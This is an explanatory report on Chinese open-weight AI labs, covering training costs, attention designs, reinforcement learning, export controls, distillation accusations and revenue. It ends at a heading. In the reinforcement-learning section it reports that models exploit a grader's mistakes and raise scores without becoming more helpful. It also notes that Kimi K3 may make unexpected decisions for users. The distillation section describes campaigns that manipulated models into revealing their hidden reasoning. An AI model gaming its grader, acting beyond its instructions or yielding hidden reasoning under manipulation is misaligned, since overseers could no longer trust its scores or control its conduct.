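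DeepSeek's best-known number is $5.576 million, its estimate of the cost of training V3. Training took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. About 2.66 million of those hours went into the main training run, which lasted less than two months on 2,048 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and all the training after that took 5,000.

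The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips, since it is only the number of chip hours multiplied by an assumed rental rate. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an early R1-type model, and 5,000 chip hours can hardly have covered that model's training as well. The figure is therefore the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already knows exactly what to do. Many people who were shocked by it in January 2025 were comparing it with American companies' entire budgets.

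The number of chip hours is believable, though. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the main run's chip hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to estimate that the run took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 fits the usual relationship between size, data and compute, and it needed few chip hours because it activated few parameters and kept its chips busy.

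DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But rounding errors can build up at this lower precision. The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, which in one test led to errors of nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 numbers. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of what 16-bit numbers gave. V4 and K3 store their experts' weights in 4 bits.

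A failed training run wastes the computing power spent on it. V3 trained smoothly, but V4's error repeatedly jumped, even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It found that the jumps stopped if the router chose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters. This slows training by about 20 percent, so the software does it only for a while after a jump. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

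### Attention on long inputs

Attention compares each new token with the ones before it. For every earlier token, each layer stores a key, which it matches against the new token, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. If a text doubles in length, the stored keys and values take twice as much memory, and the total number of comparisons roughly quadruples. This matters more now than it did for early chatbots, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and agents keep adding files, commands and results to the text they process.

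DeepSeek's first remedy, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the stored data. V3 makes 128 separate comparisons, called heads, per layer. In an ordinary design, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 that encode the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from these as needed. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the memory from about 510 gigabytes to 9.

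Few developers would have used the 510-gigabyte version. A common alternative lets groups of heads share keys and values, and typically stores 2,048 numbers per token and layer. DeepSeek's method needs between a quarter and a third of that memory, but it may reduce quality somewhat. In small-scale tests for *GLM-5*, Z.ai found that a model using DeepSeek's method solved 33.5 percent of a set of programming problems, against 38.5 percent for one with shared keys and values. Changing the training algorithm to adjust each head separately recovered more than half of the difference.

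Compression makes each stored token smaller, but the model still has to look at all of them. DeepSeek sparse attention, which the company described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), adds a small, fast component called the lightning indexer that decides which earlier tokens are worth reading. For a new token t and an earlier token s, it computes

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ),

where kₛ is a short description of the earlier token, the qⱼ are several short queries from the new token, wⱼ is the importance of each query, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Full attention then reads only the k tokens with the highest scores. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the work of the main attention for a text of length L falls from the order of L² to L × k. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but it does so with much shorter vectors.

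Z.ai adopted this design for GLM-5 and reports that, in practice, it cuts attention computing on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Z.ai first trained the model with ordinary attention, then adapted it to the new design using 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of all its training tokens. DeepSeek had used 944 billion for the same step.

Z.ai calls the method "lossless by construction" because the indexer considers every earlier token before choosing. In Z.ai's own results on four tests with 128,000-token texts, however, the adapted model tied on one, improved on two and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on the last, which requires combining facts from several documents. The alternatives were clearly worse. In one, Z.ai let every second layer of a smaller model see only the nearest tokens, and the model's score on a long-text test fell from 75 to 45, even with further training.

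V4 combines selection with compression across tokens. Most of its layers alternate between two types. The first merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, and the indexer picks 1,024 of these entries to read (in V4-Pro). The second merges every 128 tokens and reads all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of input, the first type has 250,000 entries to choose from and the second has about 7,800. Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's computing per token and 10 percent of its attention memory, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. The estimates for V4-Flash are 10 percent and 7 percent. The savings are much smaller for a short question, because attention is a small part of the computing.

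Moonshot instead used linear attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers, according to the model card. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token, so its memory use doesn't grow as the text gets longer. But the summary loses details. When Z.ai converted half the layers of a small model to linear attention, in two different ways, the model lost 8 and 11 points on the same long-text test. K3's other 24 layers use a form of DeepSeek's latent attention and can still look up exact passages.

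### Reinforcement learning, from mathematics to agents

Training on text teaches a model what people write. To make it better at solving problems, labs have it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. For this training, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in R1 and has kept it for V4.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage:

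Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1 point while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

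Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single step. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The older standard method, PPO, normally trains a second large network to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the group's average, which saves the memory and computing the second network would need.

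*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first applied this to V3 without showing it any worked examples, in an experiment called R1-Zero. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and it reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The answers also grew longer, and the model began, without being shown how, to go back over its steps and try other approaches.

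R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. Helpfulness can't be checked against a correct answer, so DeepSeek needed a neural network to judge it after all. It used this judge only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model's scores rose without its answers becoming more helpful.

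An agent that writes software is harder to train this way. It needs a computer to work on, a single attempt may take hundreds of actions, and some attempts last much longer than others. Moonshot generated practice tasks on a large scale to make up for a shortage of them, and trained K2 in both real and simulated environments. If every chip has to wait for the slowest attempt before the model can learn, much of the hardware sits idle, so for GLM-5 Z.ai used some chips to generate attempts continuously and others to do the training. Z.ai trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general behavior. At each stage it also had the model learn from its own earlier versions so that it wouldn't lose skills it had already learned.

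For V4, DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated practice computers at once. More urgent jobs can interrupt a training job at any time, which lets DeepSeek share a limited number of chips between them. If the software restarted every unfinished answer from the beginning, short answers would be more likely than long ones to finish before the next interruption, and the model would learn to write short answers. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token after an interruption.

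DeepSeek also stopped training one model on everything together. It used GRPO to train more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The single model writes its own answers, and training moves its predictions toward those of the relevant specialist. For tasks without an answer key, V4 grades its own attempts against written criteria, and training improves its grading along with its answers. With R1, DeepSeek had tried to avoid using neural networks as judges. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is robust, but outsiders have little evidence on whether a model can learn to score its own answers too highly.

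This training affects how the models behave. Moonshot warns that K3, which it trained mainly on long and difficult tasks, may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear.

### Chips and export controls

The American export controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. In October 2023 the US government banned sales of the H800 to China as well. In December 2025 it said it would allow sales of the newer H200 to approved Chinese customers. Moonshot used H200s in its tests of K3 in 2026, along with chips from an "alternative vendor" that it did not name.

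Slow connections are especially a problem for a mixture of experts, because the experts are spread over many chips and every token has to be sent to several of them. According to DeepSeek, V3's chips would have needed about as much time to communicate as to calculate. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote a schedule that lets the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. For V4, they refined the schedule until one gigabyte per second of connection speed was enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second. They tested it on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, where it ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as good conventional software.

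The difference in total compute remains large. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) reports that K2.5 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would account for only half of that compute. Including the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train K2 brings the total almost exactly to Epoch's figure, so Epoch presumably treats K2.5 as K2 with further training. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is roughly 11 times higher, at more than 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That estimate is speculative because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of training data. If it is about right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight months after GPT-5, used less than a sixth of its compute.

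Data centers show a similar imbalance. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. The controls have mostly covered the sale and shipment of chips rather than their rental. A comparison of sites like Horinger and Colossus 2 therefore probably exaggerates the labs' disadvantage, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training happens abroad.

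Chinese chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. Z.ai had adapted GLM-5 to seven domestic chip platforms by the day of its release. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode. Fine-tuning is more demanding than running a model, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning all the parameters of the V4 models on a large Ascend system. Neither Huawei example shows that a lab can train a leading model from scratch on the company's chips. That would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, with much less room for faults.

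### Did scarcity make the labs efficient?

V3's communication system is the best evidence that limited computing power shaped the models' design. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code to work around the H800's slower communication between chips, a weakness created by the export controls. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this. One would also expect labs that are short of chips to use sparse attention and low-precision arithmetic.

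But every developer gains from lower costs, and many of the ideas came from elsewhere. Google's researchers were building mixtures of experts years before the export controls. Muon, the training algorithm that K2, GLM-5 and V4 all use in some form, came from American researchers in 2024, and Moonshot then adapted it to large models. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's publications for some of V4's techniques, including a limit on extreme values that helped steady its training. Closed labs may well use equally efficient designs, but they publish too little for anyone to check. Scarcity probably affected which problems the Chinese labs worked on first, more than it gave them ideas that nobody else had. Their habit of publishing also helped, because each lab could skip experiments that another had already run.

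Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took a similar amount of compute to Kimi K2.5, but it scored 7.4 points lower on Epoch's index. OpenAI also had far more computing power than Moonshot, so a lack of it doesn't explain why American open-weight models were behind in early 2026. The comparison doesn't prove that Moonshot was the more efficient developer, because K2.5 came out almost six months later, when better methods were available, and has more than eight times as many total parameters. OpenAI deliberately made gpt-oss-120b small enough to run on a single chip, and smaller models tend to know fewer facts. For example, V4-Flash answered 30 percent of the questions on a factual quiz correctly, while the larger V4-Pro answered 55 percent correctly.

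The labs have also used their efficiency gains to build bigger models. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did, but K3 has more than three times as many active parameters, so it needs more than three times as much arithmetic to generate each token. The computing power needed grows with every user, and after K3's launch in July 2026, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions.

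## How much the models owe to American ones

American AI companies offer another explanation for the Chinese labs' progress, accusing them of training their models on answers from Claude and GPT. There is fairly strong evidence that several labs collected such answers on a large scale. It is much harder to show that these answers account for the models' quality, and they explain little of the Chinese lead over American open-weight models.

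### Two forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most large developers use it on their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI companies, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one with little loss of performance.

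In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has more than 100,000 entries. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v, t) · log [p(v, t) / q(v, t)],

where p(v, t) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v at position t in the text, and q(v, t) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree everywhere. DeepSeek used a variant of this method to merge V4's specialist models into one.

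An outsider can rarely do this with a closed model, because an API usually returns only text. The student then trains on the tokens the teacher actually wrote:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ, t),

where yₜ is the teacher's token at position t. Suppose the teacher gave "so" a probability of 60 percent and "therefore" 30 percent, and wrote "so". With the first formula the student learns both numbers, while with the second it learns only that "so" came next. Over enough samples, the second formula leads to the same probabilities, but it takes far more text. It is also the ordinary loss for training on human writing, so a lab can add a teacher's answers to its other training data without changing its methods.

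DeepSeek's small R1 models are an undisputed example of training one model on another's output, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and published its method. It trained six Qwen and Llama models on the text of about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version then scored 72.6 percent on AIME, close to R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek instead gave the same Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it reached only 47 percent. For a small model, learning from a good teacher's output took less computing power than reinforcement learning and produced better results. DeepSeek also concluded that surpassing the teacher would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

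### The accusations and DeepSeek's reply

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. When R1 came out, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 12, 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected new methods of getting around its defenses, Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026).

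Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on February 23 with more detail. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to Anthropic:

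- MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
- Moonshot was responsible for over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.
- DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000. It had Claude grade answers against written criteria, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and produce replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

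Anthropic said it had identified the labs, and in some cases individual researchers, with high confidence from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify the attribution, but the behavior it describes would be hard to mistake for ordinary use.

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, offered no hard evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so material collected from that month onward could have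 helped K3.1 Pro but probably came too late for K3.

DeepSeek has denied part of this. In the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in the last stage of V3's pretraining, though V3 may have learned from such text indirectly because many web pages contain it. This would explain why early DeepSeek models sometimes called themselves ChatGPT. The denial came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't cover Claude or the later models. Some people in China have been more candid. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

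The broadest claim is in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the committee's Republican chairman released in November with the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms are helping to supply the training data. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models but cannot know how they were trained, so for evidence of how the models were trained, the committees had to rely on the American labs, classified briefings and published research.

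### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Lambert estimates that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS, which works out at roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. If the exchanges were about equally long for all three labs, the amounts compare as follows with a training run of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of V3's or K2's, and with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1:

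| Lab | Estimated tokens | Share of a 15-trillion-token run | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.01–0.03% | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 32–85 billion | 0.2–0.6% | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 122–325 billion | 0.8–2.2% | 19–51 |

The comparison with fine-tuning data is more informative, because a lab would use carefully chosen answers mainly in the later stages of training. By that standard, Moonshot and MiniMax took a lot. CNAS writes that the total, even divided among the three labs, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". But an equal share would be only 8 to 21 times as large as that data, and DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than it.

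CNAS also argues that distillation would be a strange mistake for these companies to make if it didn't help them. They presumably do benefit, but they spent too little to prove that the benefit was large. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for its Opus models in February 2026, so even 400 billion tokens would have cost the three companies a total of $10 million.

Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected, and only on its own models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that by October the company had refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Some of those customers may not have been Chinese labs, and the refused traffic produced no outputs to train on. But its volume suggests that demand for distillation was several times larger than the February figures.

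Token counts also understate some of the most useful help a teacher model can give. A grade may be only a few tokens long, yet it determines which answers a student model learns from during reinforcement learning. If all of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had been grades, they would have covered only about 3 percent of the 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero wrote during training. DeepSeek could have got more out of them by training its own grader on them.

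### What a student can learn this way

Distillation is best at teaching a model how to approach a task, including how to break up a problem, when to run a test, and what to do when a command fails. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable for this. Anthropic trained a student model on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and it scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. A student that received only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent, 许 reports. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security. These experiments measure how much hiding the reasoning weakens the student, not the total gain from distillation. CNAS explains that nobody outside the labs can measure that total for a leading Chinese model, because they would have to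 train the model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they lack both the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars the runs would cost.

Broad knowledge is harder to transfer. A student model can learn only the facts that appear in the teacher's answers, and a few hundred billion tokens on coding and tool use contain few of the facts found in 15 trillion tokens of general text. The labs also couldn't learn from Claude's answers how to design a sparse attention system or keep thousands of chips busy, so they had to do that work themselves.

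R1-Zero's gains in mathematics are the clearest case of progress that didn't depend on another model's reasoning, because they came from reinforcement learning alone. Its base model, V3, may have been trained on some text from OpenAI's models, but that can't account for gains made after V3's training had ended.

The list of accused labs doesn't match the February 2026 rankings well either. MiniMax made about four fifths of the exchanges Anthropic reported, but Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba held the top three places among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's February account named only Moonshot of these three. This is weak evidence, because a lab may have gone undetected or used another company's models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accused Z.ai of distilling American models' cybersecurity skills.

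Chinese models do best in coding and are weaker on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had learned from Claude's coding sessions. But a lab with few chips might also focus on coding because customers pay for it. CNAS acknowledges that the pattern fits both explanations but still considers the evidence strong enough for the government to act on. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, instead wants policymakers to ask first how much distillation contributes.

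Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extraction. The evidence above makes this plausible for coding agents, but it remains unproven for the models as a whole. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because it competes with these labs, supports export controls, and cites distillation to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

Better evidence may come from the closed labs' new defenses. Anthropic estimates that it has cut the amount of data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. If Chinese labs depend on this material, the models they train from now on should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, too early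 to show an effect.

### Training data for sale

Chinese labs also buy training data from American companies, and almost no law prevents them. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) calls for the government to ban the sales and reports that the six largest Chinese labs spend more than $500 million a year with US data firms. That is fifty times the highest estimate above of what the 16 million exchanges would have cost.

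The firms, among them Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, sell expert-written examples and simulated workplaces where agents practice. Each workplace needs software, tasks and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. For one set of tests, Mercor had 256 professionals, including former consultants, bankers and lawyers, spend five to ten days each building simulated companies. A good imitation of an office chat program costs about $300,000, so $500 million would buy more than 1,600.

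SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that Surge sold practice environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. China has few such suppliers. Dagher writes that Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Practice environments let a model find solutions that no teacher model has shown it, so these purchases may have mattered as much to the coding agents as distillation did. But American developers can buy from the same firms.

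### Why American open models didn't gain as much

American developers of open-weight models could also collect Claude's answers, but AI companies' terms of use forbid customers from replicating a leading model without permission, according to The Edge Singapore. An American company that broke these terms could lose its account and be sued at home. Chinese labs have less to lose, since Anthropic already refuses to sell to them and would struggle to enforce a judgment in China. This gives them an advantage over an American startup with no strong model of its own.

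Meta wants to reduce that advantage by giving American developers more freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government to act against distillation as a national security threat, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), and officials had threatened sanctions. In an essay of August 10, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the US should instead remove obstacles for its own open-weight developers, including restrictions on distillation and data use. He defended the principle "you can learn from anything you can observe", as quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, and complained that American labs face many restrictions on training data that foreign labs don't. Meta would gain from being allowed to learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because its own recent models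 had fallen short of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it ironic that Anthropic complained about distillation after training its models on huge amounts of internet data without asking, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

The largest American companies don't need anyone's permission to distill, because they have strong models of their own to distill from. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta trained its small open-weight Muse Glimmer models on its larger Muse Spark. OpenAI had better access to its own models than any outside distiller, including their hidden reasoning and full output probabilities. Yet its gpt-oss-120b was well behind Kimi K2.5 in February 2026, and a shortage of good models to distill from can't explain that gap.

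American labs can also learn from Chinese models. CNAS warns that once one Chinese lab has trained a model to copy Claude's skills and published it, other Chinese labs can freely distill those skills from it. American labs can do the same. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation, and anyone who downloads the weights can use the model's full output probabilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI withhold for their own models.

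## Why the labs give their weights away

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy from the Indian think tank Takshashila, estimates that training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million. A lab that publishes the weights lets anyone use the model, including competitors. The Chinese labs accepted this mainly because they were latecomers. Few people outside China knew them or would have paid for their models, and free weights brought them users, a reputation and investors. The Chinese government encourages open release, but the companies seem to have chosen it first, for commercial reasons. As their models have improved, some of them have started attaching conditions or keeping their best models closed.

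### What a lab gains

In March 2024, when Moonshot still kept its models closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational". He expected the laggards to do it, since nobody would value their models otherwise. By August 2025 Moonshot had released Kimi K2 openly, and Yang called open release a mixture of conviction and market strategy. He expected it to bring in customers, such as a startup that wanted to train a specialized legal agent on top of K2, but he didn't expect it to improve the base model.

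Open weights make foreign customers easier to win because they don't have to send their data to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based providers' computers. But a House investigation found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore made no money from Airbnb, but it gained a well-known American user that it might never have had as a customer.

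Open weights also let other companies serve a model when the lab that made it is short of chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, hosting providers could serve the customers it had been turning away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that the chip shortage doesn't fully explain open release but makes it more attractive.

Kotasthane and colleagues think the shortage matters much less. They write that Chinese cloud providers have had spare capacity for running models. If the shortage explained why labs publish their weights, they argue, labs with few chips would publish and companies with many would stay closed. Instead, Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, has published more than anyone else, while several small startups tried to stay closed. Meta, which faced no export controls, also published its weights.

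Their argument fits 2023 to 2025 well but 2026 less well. Idle computers are useful to Moonshot only if they can run a model that needs at least 64 closely linked AI chips, and much of the spare capacity is in remote provinces or on older hardware. Alibaba has also begun to keep some of its best models closed, while Moonshot, which is short of chips, still publishes its flagship model. This is closer to the pattern Kotasthane and colleagues said a shortage would produce. Scarcity probably isn't why the labs began giving their weights away, but it gives Moonshot a good reason to continue.

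In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned his company respect. He also thought that keeping a model closed would give only temporary protection, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. Respect can help a lab recruit engineers and raise money. Widely downloaded models helped Moonshot and MiniMax do both, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

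The prospect of outsiders improving their models is a weaker motive for the labs. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen to Hugging Face. One of them, a video-captioning model made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was the site's most downloaded model late that year. But most of the benefit goes to whoever makes the derivative. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers sends nothing back to Alibaba unless it chooses to publish its changes. The labs learn more from each other's releases. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI compares them to a study group that nobody organized, and says they share because they "cannot win on a closed-source basis".

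Free weights also put pressure on the prices of closed models. A customer who can get a nearly equivalent model for little more than the cost of running it has less reason to pay OpenAI or Anthropic. If those companies earn less, they have less to spend on the next generation of models. Kotasthane and colleagues consider this a motive, though they acknowledge that businesses still pay high prices for the newest closed models. It is an odd motive for a small lab, which sells access to the same model it has made cheap. The lab bears that cost alone, while every competitor of the American companies benefits.

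Alibaba is in a better position because it also sells the computing that people use to run the models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models increase demand for AI and therefore for Alibaba's cloud. The company's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September quarter of 2025, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models. But demand for AI computing was rising everywhere, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from Qwen. In February 2026 Tsai said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source. That description fits Moonshot and Z.ai much better than Alibaba.

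### How Moonshot and Z.ai earn money

Both companies sell subscriptions and API access to models that people can also download. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Willison reported at its launch. It also offers a version that runs two to three times as fast for about twice the price.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro now costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens on a standard mix of three input tokens to one output token, a quarter of the price of GPT-5.2. K3.1 Pro costs $4 on the same mix. The price rose partly because the K3 models are larger and take much more computing to run than K2.5. But Moonshot could hardly have charged that much when few people had heard of it.

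A hosting provider can undercut the lab that trained a model because the provider doesn't have to recover the cost of training. Suppose a lab spends $200 million on training and sells 100 trillion tokens before the model becomes obsolete. The lab then has to earn $2 per million tokens to cover the training. If the chips and electricity for a million tokens cost another $1, the lab needs to charge $3 to break even. A hosting provider with the same running costs makes a profit at $1.50. An American provider may also have better chips than the lab, which would lower its running costs.

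The lab can still sell the model before anyone else has the weights, it knows best how to run it, and some customers will pay more to get the model from its maker. But according to BestHub, a Chinese technology site, the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu began selling coding subscriptions built on open models for well below what the labs charged. Alibaba therefore competes with Moonshot and Z.ai as a hosting provider while owning shares in both.

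Moonshot responded with Kimi K3's license, which requires most hosting providers to make an agreement with the company. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Willison noted that seven providers were selling K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most at $3 per million input tokens. Providers normally compete on price when a model has no such restriction, so the agreements may have limited undercutting. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the revenue Moonshot gets.

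A customer who gets Kimi through one of these companies may have fewer rights than one who downloads it. Databricks, an American data company, sells Moonshot's models as part of its service and calls them "proprietary". Databricks' terms forbid customers from using the models' output to develop a competing AI system, a restriction that is not in Kimi K3's own license.

Investors cover much of the gap between what the labs earn and what they spend. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Z.ai listed at about the same time. Open weights probably help the labs raise money, because investors and analysts can see how many people use a model and what independent testers think of it. But the foreword to the joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee says that leading Chinese developers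 are still making heavy losses. Stanford HAI was uncertain in late 2025 whether any of the labs' ways of earning money from open models would last.

### What the licenses allow

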